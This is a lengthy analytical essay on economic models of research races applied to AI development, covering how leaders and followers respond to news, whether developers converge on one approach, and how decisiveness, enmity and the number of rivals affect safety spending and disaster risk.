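Firms can duplicate each other's work even when nothing is hidden. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms choosing between an established method, which has a known discovery rate, and an innovative one, which either works faster or never works. Each firm sees what the other is trying, and both lose confidence in the innovative method as it keeps failing. Equally able firms abandon it at the point that brings the discovery soonest. If one firm is better at using it, the weaker firm stays with it longer than would maximise their joint profit.

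Suppose the established method has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. The innovative method, if it works, gives the stronger firm a rate of 0.4 and the weaker firm 0.2. The discovery comes soonest if the weaker firm switches to the established method when its confidence that the innovative one works falls to 50 per cent, since the two methods are then equally fast for it. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, Das and Klein's equations imply that the weaker firm keeps trying the innovative method until its confidence falls to about 42 per cent. Its failures discourage the stronger firm, which then gives up sooner on a method at which it has the advantage. If the firms maximised their joint profit, the weaker one would switch at about 74 per cent and leave the innovative method to the stronger.

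As is common in this literature, Das and Klein fix the amount of research each firm does, so their model can show only how firms divide it. Dasgupta and Maskin let spending vary, but they compare it with the level that would be best for society and don't examine how it changes when firms learn something. The prediction that total effort rises when the right approach becomes known rests on reasoning like that in the two-laboratory example, and on its assumption that a laboratory can switch approaches without losing anything. A laboratory with years of expertise in the losing approach may respond differently.

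### How open the question is for AI

By 2026 most of the money in AI was invested in one broad approach, and its backers expected that to continue. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind plans on that basis in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define the current approach loosely as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and making the algorithms more efficient. Computation in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and they thought this growth could plausibly continue until 2030.

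Shah and colleagues also argue that the current approach has a first-mover advantage. Companies have bought hardware and planned data centres to suit it, and a new approach could not use them as efficiently. Universities and companies have trained a workforce in its methods. As long as the current approach keeps producing results, investors have less reason to pay for slower and riskier alternatives. Shah and colleagues note that the rising cost of the largest systems makes a cheaper approach more attractive, but they expect the great majority of investment to stay with the current approach.

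Their last argument is that no mature alternative is nearly as promising. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If investors neglect the alternatives because the main approach is doing well, few will mature, whether or not they could have worked. The models of crowding predict the same pattern of funding either way.

In Google DeepMind's later paper, *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are less confident about the current approach, which they describe as training large models on human data, fine-tuning them and giving them more computation when they answer. They report "relatively broad consensus" that this won't reach even human-level AI. The missing pieces they list include much longer memory and the ability to keep learning after training. They also discuss four routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations of people: more scaling, new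 kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Genewein and colleagues regard the missing pieces as evolutions of the current approach, which large research communities are already working on, and Shah and colleagues' definition is loose enough to include them. Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures, are nearly impossible to predict and most likely to come if the current approach reaches a limit. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore lean heavily towards the view that scaled-up learning is the way forward. Which additions it needs is still open, so developers have plenty of room to try different ones within the same broad approach.

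Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher pursuing an alternative to large language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", which learn to predict what happens in the physical world, at his start-up, AMI. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising \$1 billion for this work. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in October 2026 LeCun granted that language models do very well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He contrasted these with driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice, though no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

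Success in mathematics therefore does little to settle this dispute. Genewein and colleagues cite results such as OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. LeCun could accept every such result and keep his position, but a general-purpose household robot built around a language model would be much harder for him to explain.

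It is also unclear how different his approach is. Shah and colleagues give computer copies of human brains and systems that make little use of learning as examples of a real alternative. World models that learn from large amounts of data arguably fit their definition of the current approach. If so, a company that had bet on language models could probably use many of its chips for world models, though its staff would have more to learn.

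Partial evidence may already have led AI developers to largely converge on one approach, despite the doubt that remains. In the two-laboratory example, 59 per cent confidence was enough to bring both laboratories to the same approach, and the advantages in hardware and expertise that Shah and colleagues describe would lower that figure. If developers have largely converged, proof that the current approach suffices would have less effect now than it would have had when opinion was evenly divided. In the example, going from 80 per cent confidence to certainty raises total spending by 36 per cent, compared with 78 per cent from even odds, and neither laboratory changes approach. Evidence against the favoured approach would cause more laboratories to switch. If confidence fell from 80 per cent back to even odds, the two laboratories would again pursue different approaches, and their total spending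 would drop by almost a quarter.

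## How the leader and the followers each respond

The two laboratories in the example were equals, so they responded to news in the same way. When one developer is ahead, the same news can make the leader speed up and the follower give up, or the reverse. The responses depend largely on whether the follower still has a chance of overtaking the leader, and on how large the prize is compared with the cost of trying.

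### When a small lead settles the race

Fudenberg and colleagues model a race in which everybody knows how hard the goal is and a firm's discovery rate grows with its experience. The firm that started first therefore keeps the higher rate as long as it goes on working. The race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end, so the second firm drops out at once, even if it started only a day late and would have had an almost even chance of winning.

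Research loses money at first because a discovery is unlikely, but a firm with enough experience expects to profit from continuing, even against a rival. The leader reaches that point first and will not leave after that. The follower, which hasn't reached it yet, would then expect a loss and have to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

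The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, pulling ahead in progress and becoming the favourite. This can happen by luck, when research comes in stages and the follower finishes the first stage sooner. It can also happen because firms see each other's work only after a delay.

Fudenberg and colleagues study delay using a race with a fixed number of steps. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost, and it learns what its rival did only afterwards. Near the end of the race, firms that are level both take two steps per period. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

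When the gap is one step, both firms have to be unpredictable. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower sprints, taking two steps at once, and the leader doesn't, they finish level and each has an even chance of the prize. The model's equations imply that the leader sprints 80 per cent of the time, so a follower that sprints has a 20 per cent chance of drawing level. That chance is worth 10, which is what the sprint costs. The follower quits 88 per cent of the time, because sprinting the other 12 per cent is enough to give the leader a reason to sprint.

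A bigger prize makes no difference to a follower that is two steps behind, since it can't win. Faster information makes the follower's position worse. As the information delay shrinks towards zero, only firms that are exactly level keep competing, because a leader that sees a follower speed up can respond in time. In this race, news of a clear gap slows both firms, since the follower drops out and the leader no longer has a rival to outrun, which is one of the strongest arguments for letting developers know who is ahead.

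### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

When luck matters more and firms can choose how hard to work, a follower often cuts back instead of quitting. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached similar conclusions for a race with two equally difficult stages. In their model, breakthroughs come at random, and each firm knows at once when its rival has finished the first stage.

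The table shows results from their equations for a prize of 100, with no interest and no fixed costs. A firm with a rate $h$ of finishing its current stage pays $100h^2$ a year.

| Progress so far | Gain from the next breakthrough | Rate of finishing the current stage, per year | Combined spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has finished the first stage | 36 each | 0.18 each | 6.4 |
| One has finished it | Leader 38, follower 25 | Leader 0.19, follower 0.13 | 5.2 |
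| Both have finished it | 67 each | 0.33 each | 22.2 |

A firm's effort is proportional to how much it would gain from its next breakthrough. The leader's next breakthrough wins the prize, but the leader already expects to win most of the time, so it gains only 38. The follower's next breakthrough only brings it level with the leader. When both firms are on the last stage, each has a great deal to gain and neither is more likely to win.

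In this example, the first breakthrough lowers total spending by a fifth. The leader spends 12 per cent more, while the follower's spending halves. If the follower then catches up, total spending more than quadruples. Grossman and Shapiro point out that a leader that licenses its first-stage result to its rival creates the same competition. News that a laboratory has passed a milestone can therefore reduce total spending, while a description of how it did so can increase spending by helping the follower catch up.

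A first breakthrough doesn't always calm the race. Grossman and Shapiro constructed cases in which either firm speeds up or slows down when one takes the lead. In their simulations, which covered a wide range of prizes, costs and interest rates, the follower never sped up, but they found one example by algebra in which it does. In that example, firms can choose only between a slow pace that costs nothing and a fast one that costs money, and both start slowly. When one firm completes the first stage, it switches to the fast pace, and the other responds by doing the same. A follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high, the prize was small, extra speed was expensive or firms were impatient.

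### Followers that work harder

In Grossman and Shapiro's race, as in Loury's, past work on a stage doesn't improve a firm's present chances. In Doraszelski's model, by contrast, a firm's discovery rate comes partly from its current effort and partly from its accumulated knowledge. A leader with a lot of knowledge can ease off, because that knowledge gives it a chance of success even without further spending. The follower has less knowledge to rely on, so it spends more than the leader and tends to catch up.

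A larger prize can also change how a firm reacts to a rival's progress. In one version of Doraszelski's model, firms cut their effort as their rival's knowledge grew if the prize was small, but raised it if the prize was a hundred times larger. As in Lee and Wilde's result, this is because a firm has to pay for extra effort only briefly when a rival is close to success.

Doraszelski was motivated by the fact that real followers often fight back. When Transmeta unveiled a very low-power computer chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001 and announced further technology intended to put Intel ahead a year or two later. He also cites several field studies of lagging firms that tried to catch up, though he claims this only for some cases.

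His result has an exception that may matter for AI. If each addition to a firm's knowledge raises its discovery rate by more than the last, the follower spends less than the leader at first and outspends it only later. AI that helps to improve AI would produce such increasing returns. The developer with the best systems could then have a reason to work harder as its lead grew, at least for a while.

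Followers can also change approach. *Two Ways to the Top* describes a model in which a firm can use a standard method, which costs more the further behind the firm is, or a "crazy" method, which is less likely to succeed but costs the same at any distance. A follower that is far enough behind switches to the crazy method and takes the lead if it succeeds once. Learning that the leader is far ahead might therefore reduce some of the crowding that occurs when developers favour the same approach. A follower may also try to catch up by cutting safety work.

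### When a rival's success is good news

Developers of advanced AI don't know how hard their goal is, so they can learn about its difficulty from a rival's success. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, was the first to separate two effects of such a success. It widens the gap, which hurts the follower. It also suggests that the task may be easier than the follower feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* summarizes Choi as finding that the success always benefits the opponent, but Choi's abstract describes a firm with mixed feelings, whose reaction depends on which effect is larger.

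OpenAI seems to have reacted to the second effect during its work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) notes that OpenAI, by its own account, began a targeted effort on the problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A bare rumour of success reveals little about the method, but it suggests that the problem can be solved.

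Dosis and Muthoo worked out which effect wins. Their race has a research stage and a development stage, and nobody knows at the start whether the technology works. If it does, a firm at full effort has a chance $p$ of finishing its current stage in each period, and each period of work costs $c$. Once one firm finishes the research stage, both are certain that the technology works. The follower then stays in the race only if the prize $v$ is large enough:

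$$v>\frac{2c}{p(2-p)}+\frac{2c}{p(1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1. In each period the follower has a 10 per cent chance of finishing its stage and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of not finishing, so the follower pays 1 for a 9 per cent chance of drawing level. The follower should therefore stay only if drawing level is worth at least 11.1. A firm in a level race expects half the prize, minus about 5.3 in further costs, so half the prize must be at least 16.4 and the whole prize at least about 32.7. By comparison, a firm working alone would expect to spend 20 on completing both stages. If the periods are very short, the follower stays when the prize is more than one and a half times what a single firm would expect to spend on the whole project.

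In Dosis and Muthoo's model, once one firm finishes the research stage, the other either goes to full effort or stops, so a small difference in the prize can reverse the follower's reaction. With a prize of 40 and a 45 per cent belief that the technology works, their formulas imply that each firm starts at 56 per cent of full effort, and the follower goes to full effort after the first success. With a prize of 30 and a 55 per cent belief, both start at full effort, and the follower stops after the first success.

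The leader is worse off when the follower stays in the race. When the prize rises past 32.7, the value of being ahead drops from 22.7 to 17.2 because the follower now stays for the rest of the race. This makes the first breakthrough less attractive, so firms that have had no success give up sooner. They quit when their belief in the technology falls to 58 per cent if the prize is just above 32.7, compared with 44 per cent if it is just below. A slightly larger prize can therefore reduce early research but intensify the race after one firm succeeds.

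Fudenberg and colleagues found that no prize could bring back a follower that was two steps behind. In their race of steps, a leader that keeps moving can't lose a two-step lead. Luck explains the difference from Dosis and Muthoo's race, where the leader may get stuck on its last stage for years. The size of the prize matters to a follower only when a developer with a clear lead can still lose.

### Which side of the line advanced AI falls on

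Nobody has a good estimate of what winning would be worth, but developers' spending gives some idea of what they and their investors expect. *The Information*, as quoted in *Who Can Say No?* (2026), estimates that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to \$517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Companies and lenders would be unlikely to commit such sums unless they thought the prize was larger. They could be wrong, and Dosis and Muthoo's condition depends on whether the follower still believes the prize is large after falling behind.

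The condition also counts only costs the follower has yet to pay. *Who Can Say No?* notes that companies can't recover money they have already spent on building. A follower that owns its data centres needs to cover only its running costs and future purchases, so it will stay in the race for a smaller prize than a newcomer would need. Contracts it can't escape have the same effect.

In Dosis and Muthoo's model the loser gets nothing, but a company with the second-best AI system could still have many customers. A payoff for the loser makes staying in the race more attractive, but it also makes winning less urgent. In the case Doraszelski examined, firms put in less effort as the loser's payoff rose. If AI works this way, more followers will stay in the race than the winner-take-all models predict, but each will put in less effort.

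Followers in AI can also learn from the leader's published work and products. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which is faster when the gap is wider. Suppose the follower's own research covers 1 unit a month and copying closes 5 per cent of the gap each month. If the leader moves at 1.3 units a month, a gap of 12 units shrinks and levels off at 6. The follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Copying makes it easier to stay close, but it doesn't by itself give the follower hope of leapfrogging.

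For the few developers that already have the chips and staff and are only a short way behind, the prize from advanced AI is probably high enough that a rival's breakthrough would likely make them speed up. The same news could well lead a company to leave the race if it would first have to acquire the chips and staff, or if it is several breakthroughs behind. In Ding's model of two AI laboratories, signs of progress similarly encourage the competitor to invest if it can still catch up and discourage it if it can't.

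### A laboratory that built for the wrong approach

News about which approach works can itself create a leader and a follower. In the two-laboratory example, both laboratories could work on the right approach at the same cost. If instead the laboratory on the wrong approach has the wrong hardware and staff, any effort on the right one costs it three times as much, $150e^2$ instead of $50e^2$.

Writing $e_L$ for the leader's effort and $e_F$ for the follower's, the best choices are

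$$e_L=1-\frac{e_F}{2},\qquad e_F=\frac13\left(1-\frac{e_L}{2}\right),$$

which gives $e_L\approx0.91$ and $e_F\approx0.18$. The leader's spending rises from 12.5 to 41.3, and the follower's falls from 12.5 to 5.0. One laboratory has more than tripled its spending on the same news that led the other to cut its own by 60 per cent.

Total spending still rises, from 25 to about 46. That is slightly more than the 44 that two equally equipped laboratories would spend, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 93 per cent rather than 89. Raising the follower's costs further would not slow the race, because as the follower's spending falls towards zero, total spending approaches 50, the amount the leader would spend alone.

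In Fudenberg and colleagues' race of steps, by contrast, the leader slowed down when the follower quit, because it could still collect the whole prize at a slower, cheaper pace. In the two-laboratory example, each laboratory gets only one attempt, and a weaker rival makes success more valuable. So whether the race slows when a follower is discouraged depends on why the leader was hurrying. A leader that feared being overtaken can slow down, but one that wants the prize as soon as possible or has investors to repay will keep hurrying.

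AI developers appear to have both motives. The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei about pausing if everybody else paused suggest that pressure from rivals matters to them. But *Who Can Say No?* argues that the companies' investors are also counting on speed and will not let them slow down. If that is right, the leader would keep much of its pace after its closest follower dropped out.

### What volunteers do in experimental races

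In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested predictions of Harris and Vickers's model by paying people to compete in experimental races, and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were a long way behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Players who were level did invest more near the end, but Zizzo suspected this was part of a general tendency to invest more as they made progress.

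Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of Fudenberg and colleagues' race of steps. Ninety-four people played 470 races in pairs, and the first in each race to reach 16 points won 20 units. In each round, a player could invest nothing, 1 point at a cost of 0.2, or 2 points at a cost of 0.8, and could see all of the other's earlier moves. If both invested, each got an extra point, as if they had learned from each other.

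The table shows the average points invested per round. The predictions for players ahead and behind apply to gaps of at least two points, since with a one-point gap both should randomise.

| Position at the start of the round | Predicted | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order of leaders and followers matches the theory's prediction, but followers invested much more than they should have. Most of that effort was wasted, since about 95 per cent of the players who started ahead won. Leaders also kept investing more than the low-cost pace required, perhaps because the followers were still competing.

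Some of the followers' investment seems to come from inexperience. In sessions that began with short races, followers invested 0.97 points a round in the short races and 0.59 in the long ones that followed. In sessions that began with long races, they invested 1.10 in the long races and 0.95 in the short ones. Followers invested less in the second half in both orders, so they were probably learning that trying to catch up was hopeless rather than reacting to the length of the race. The prize was also worth only five Canadian dollars, so pursuing a lost cause cost them little money.

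Kassab and Xie's result fits theory better than Zizzo's, perhaps because progress in their race depended less on luck. Their players advanced by exactly as many points as they earned, so a follower could see that it would lose to any leader that kept going. Zizzo's players faced uncertain progress, which gave followers more reason to hope. Progress in AI research is also uncertain, so even developers that are clearly behind may keep spending for longer than the models of discouraged followers predict.

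Players in both experiments raced towards a goal that they knew somebody could reach. A follower could learn from a rival's progress only that it was losing, so neither experiment tested Choi's encouraging effect. The evidence for that effect comes from real research. In 1986 the physicists Bednorz and Müller announced superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, in a ceramic at 35 degrees above absolute zero, which had seemed impossibly high. Other researchers soon reached about 90 degrees. Dosis and Muthoo recount that hundreds of scientists joined the race after those researchers presented their results at a conference in New York.

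## What happens to safety spending when effort decides the race

In the races described so far, a developer could go faster only by spending more. But a developer can also go faster by taking less care, for example by testing a system for two weeks instead of two months. This takes no extra money or chips, so even a developer already at full effort can do it. Its incentive to do so depends largely on decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

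### When the best score always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a fully decisive race, in which the team with the highest performance score always builds the AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everybody.

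A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the team's enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.9, so each values a safe win by its rival at 0.1, and both know that one team is 0.3 ahead in capability. The leader sets its safety level at one third. If the follower stays behind, it has a one in three chance of seeing the leader win safely, so staying behind is worth 0.033. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.033, and winning with so little safety would also be worth only 0.033. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake, and the leader has no reason to lower its safety level further. If the leader set a higher safety level, the follower would gain by overtaking it.

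The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When the teams are tied, both choose a safety level of 0 and disaster is certain, because a team that chose any higher level would lose to one that chose a slightly lower level.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who write about states rather than companies, keep these payoffs but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. If the scores are $k_1$ and $k_2$, then

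$$P(\text{state 1 wins})=\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

The number $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If $m$ is zero, each state is equally likely to win, whatever the scores. As $m$ grows, the race approaches Armstrong and colleagues' contest, where the highest score always wins.

When two states are equally capable and know it, we can find their safety level by comparing what a state gains and loses by taking slightly less care. Let $\eta$ be the enmity and $s$ the safety level that both have chosen, and suppose one state lowers its level by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

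- Its chance of winning rises from one half by $\frac{m}{4}\varepsilon$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s-(1-\eta)s=\eta s$, so it gains $\frac{m}{4}\eta s\,\varepsilon$.
- It wins half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe by $\varepsilon$, so it loses $\frac12\varepsilon$.

The states stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

$$s=\frac{2}{m\eta},\quad\text{or } 1 \text{ if this is greater than } 1.$$

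The table uses an enmity of 0.9. Its last column comes from solving the same model for two states whose capabilities differ by a known 0.5.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of each, equal states | Disaster risk, equal states | Disaster risk, one state 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.00 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 56% | 41% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% | 53% |
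| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% | 54% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 100% | 44% |

Below a decisiveness of about 2.2, equal states don't cut safety. Above that, each doubling of decisiveness halves their safety level. Neither gains an advantage, since each still wins half the time. Counting the rival's safe wins, the value of the race to each state falls from 0.55 at a decisiveness of 2 to 0.06 at 20.

Enmity enters the formula in the same way as decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 10, lowering enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the disaster risk from 78 to 60 per cent, and lowering it to 0.2 removes the risk.

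When one state is ahead, it takes more care than the follower. At a decisiveness of 10 and a gap of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.53 and the follower's is 0.18. The follower is slightly less careful than it would be in an even race, but it wins only about one time in five.

The last column also shows that risk can fall as decisiveness rises. If luck plays no part, the follower can't win, so the only danger comes from the leader, whose safety level is 0.56. At a decisiveness of 20, the leader is a little less careful, and a reckless follower still wins one time in ten.

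Emery-Xu and colleagues prove general results that fit this pattern. When states don't know any capabilities, or know only their own, risk always rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. When capabilities are public, the proof shows only that risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is close to zero. In their simulations of the public case, which average over many possible capability gaps, risk rises steeply with decisiveness at first and falls slightly when decisiveness is above 20.

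### When losers can cause disasters too

In the model so far, only the winner's carelessness matters. But AI companies train and release powerful systems long before anyone has won, so a company that ends up losing could still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

If the two states' safety levels count equally towards the risk of disaster, the safety level of equal states with an enmity of 0.9 falls by 45 per cent. The disaster risk rises from 56 to 76 per cent at a decisiveness of 5, and from zero to 39 per cent at a decisiveness of 2. Each state takes less care because its care now also makes its rival's victory safer, which it values very little.

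These figures also depend on how bad a disaster is. Emery-Xu and colleagues give it a value of 0, which at an enmity of 0.9 is only slightly worse than a rival's safe win. If it were worth −1 instead, and only the winner's carelessness affected the risk, the safety level of equal states would double. In Tan's race to deploy, the size of the disaster made no difference, because a developer that held back faced the same danger from its rival. Here, a state can make its own victory safer by taking more care, so a worse disaster gives it more reason to do so.

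### Which findings make a race more decisive

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a race becomes more decisive as the competitors understand the research better. Decisiveness is low when the research requires searching a wide range of ideas for one that works, and high when the new technology builds on an existing one. They argue that the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as its scientists learned what a bomb would take. If they are right, a technical finding could make a race more dangerous even if nobody spends more. But their assumption fits some kinds of findings better than others.

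Learning that the goal is feasible does little to make effort more decisive. In Loury's model, a developer with twice its rival's discovery rate is twice as likely to win, both before and after they learn that their route works. Doubt about feasibility doesn't change the safety level in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula either, because it reduces the gain and the loss from cutting corners in the same proportion, as it did for states deciding whether to pause. News that the goal is reachable should therefore affect safety mainly by attracting money and new rivals.

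The link holds better for findings about which approach is right. In the example of two laboratories and two approaches, an extra percentage point of effort raised a laboratory's chance of winning the prize by half a point while the laboratories were working on different approaches, and by two thirds of a point once both knew the right one. Effort mattered more then because it could no longer go into an approach that was bound to fail.

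Armstrong and colleagues see a related danger in learning which approach works. They compare AI researchers to teams that don't know their own capability, because researchers know their resources but not how hard AI is or "what routes are most likely to lead there". In both their model and Emery-Xu and colleagues', teams that learn their own capability never become safer on average and often become less safe.

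Which approach turns out to work also matters, because a team may gain a great deal by skimping on safety with one and very little with another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where skimping gains little, which is easier to do before the whole industry has settled on one.

### When nobody knows how decisive the race is

A finding can also be about decisiveness. Suppose two equal states with an enmity of 0.9 think decisiveness is equally likely to be 2 or 18. The gain from a small cut in safety is proportional to decisiveness, so they behave as if it were 10, the average, and the disaster risk is 78 per cent.

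If both states learn that decisiveness is 18, the risk rises to 88 per cent. If they learn that it is 2, the risk falls to zero. The average risk after finding out is 44 per cent, well below the 78 per cent they started with. The average falls because the states had already given up most of their safety, so learning that effort matters more adds little risk, while learning that luck matters more lets them restore all of their safety.

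In this example, a funder that wants to prevent disaster should pay for the study, as long as both states will learn the answer whichever way it turns out. A laboratory that already knows the answer is 18 would do harm by publishing it. If only alarming answers like this came out, such studies would make the race more dangerous.

### More rivals and a fixed budget

Since news of feasibility can attract new developers, their effect on safety matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams that know nobody's capability, the safety level is

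$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

where $n$ is the number of teams, $e$ is the enmity and capabilities range from 0 to $\mu$. If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, two teams choose a level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the disaster risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five teams, that happens one time in five instead of one time in two, while a small cut in safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

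Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

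Above a critical number, firms also keep racing even though each expects to lose from the race once AGI arrives. Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the research from the authors' university, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because the firms can pay for both speed and safety. Above the critical number, extra resources make it less safe. If a finding persuades investors that advanced AI is possible, and their money goes to the few companies already in the race, AI might arrive sooner but be safer. If the money funds many new companies instead, AI would arrive sooner and probably be more dangerous.

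However, adding rivals makes some races less reckless. In a separate model by Polborn (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also find cases in which extra teams reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that weak states take more risks when capabilities are private.

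### Speed when the safety share is fixed

When effort decides the race, danger can increase even if laboratories don't take resources away from safety. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the share of computing power for safety stays at 5 per cent, and each laboratory chooses how much to put into improving its AI. Faster improvement is dangerous because it gives safety researchers less time to learn before the systems become powerful.

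Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He measures danger by adding up the disaster rate over the whole period. Under a common rule that binds every laboratory, a month is worth waiting if it reduces this total by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of receiving the rewards later. A racing laboratory demands 8.3 points, made up as follows:

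- 0.25 for receiving the rewards later
- 0.5 because the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds
- 7.5 because waiting would hurt its chance of winning the commercial prize.

The racing laboratories therefore put 50 per cent of their computing power into research on more capable AI. Under the common rule they put in 0.06 per cent, which is almost a pause. The larger share shortens the race from 69 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 to 75 per cent.

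Decisiveness in this model is the advantage of arriving early. In the main case, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. With half that decisiveness, the laboratories take 29 months to finish and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. With twice as much, they take 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. Safety gets the same share of spending in all three cases, so these differences come entirely from speed.

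How much of the extra risk Gan attributes to competition for the prize depends on whether the prize is removed before or after the laboratories count the full danger from their own research. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap between the racing risk and the coordinated risk if each laboratory still counts only a third of the danger, but only 39 per cent of that same gap if the laboratories already count the full danger. The order matters because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to danger.

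The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk, averaged over the two orders, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Its share was bound to be large because Gan tuned the strength of the contest to fit the assumed speed.

In this model, forcing laboratories to spend more on safety also makes them race faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the share spent on research into more capable AI rises from 50 to 75 per cent, because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. The laboratories divert the computing power for both increases from serving customers. They lose nothing by doing this in the model, but real companies would lose revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much real companies would speed up.

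### Whether one developer's caution spreads

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three laboratories slows to the coordinated pace, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three.

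In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't respond to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh similarly object that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't see what a rival has done and respond. In their own *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance side by side and either can stop for good. A firm would stop, even if its rival stood still, once further development added more risk than profit. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profits by 2 per cent, the firm would continue if the chance of disaster were 1 per cent but stop if it were 3 per cent.

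If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. Neither firm then goes beyond that point, which limits the race even without an agreement, provided that both firms are rational and each knows that the other is. This is less reassuring about safety work, because a firm can see much more easily that a rival has stopped training new models than that it has halved its testing.

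### What volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people online to play a race between two companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

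Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared them. But a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. Players in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose unsafe development almost equally often.

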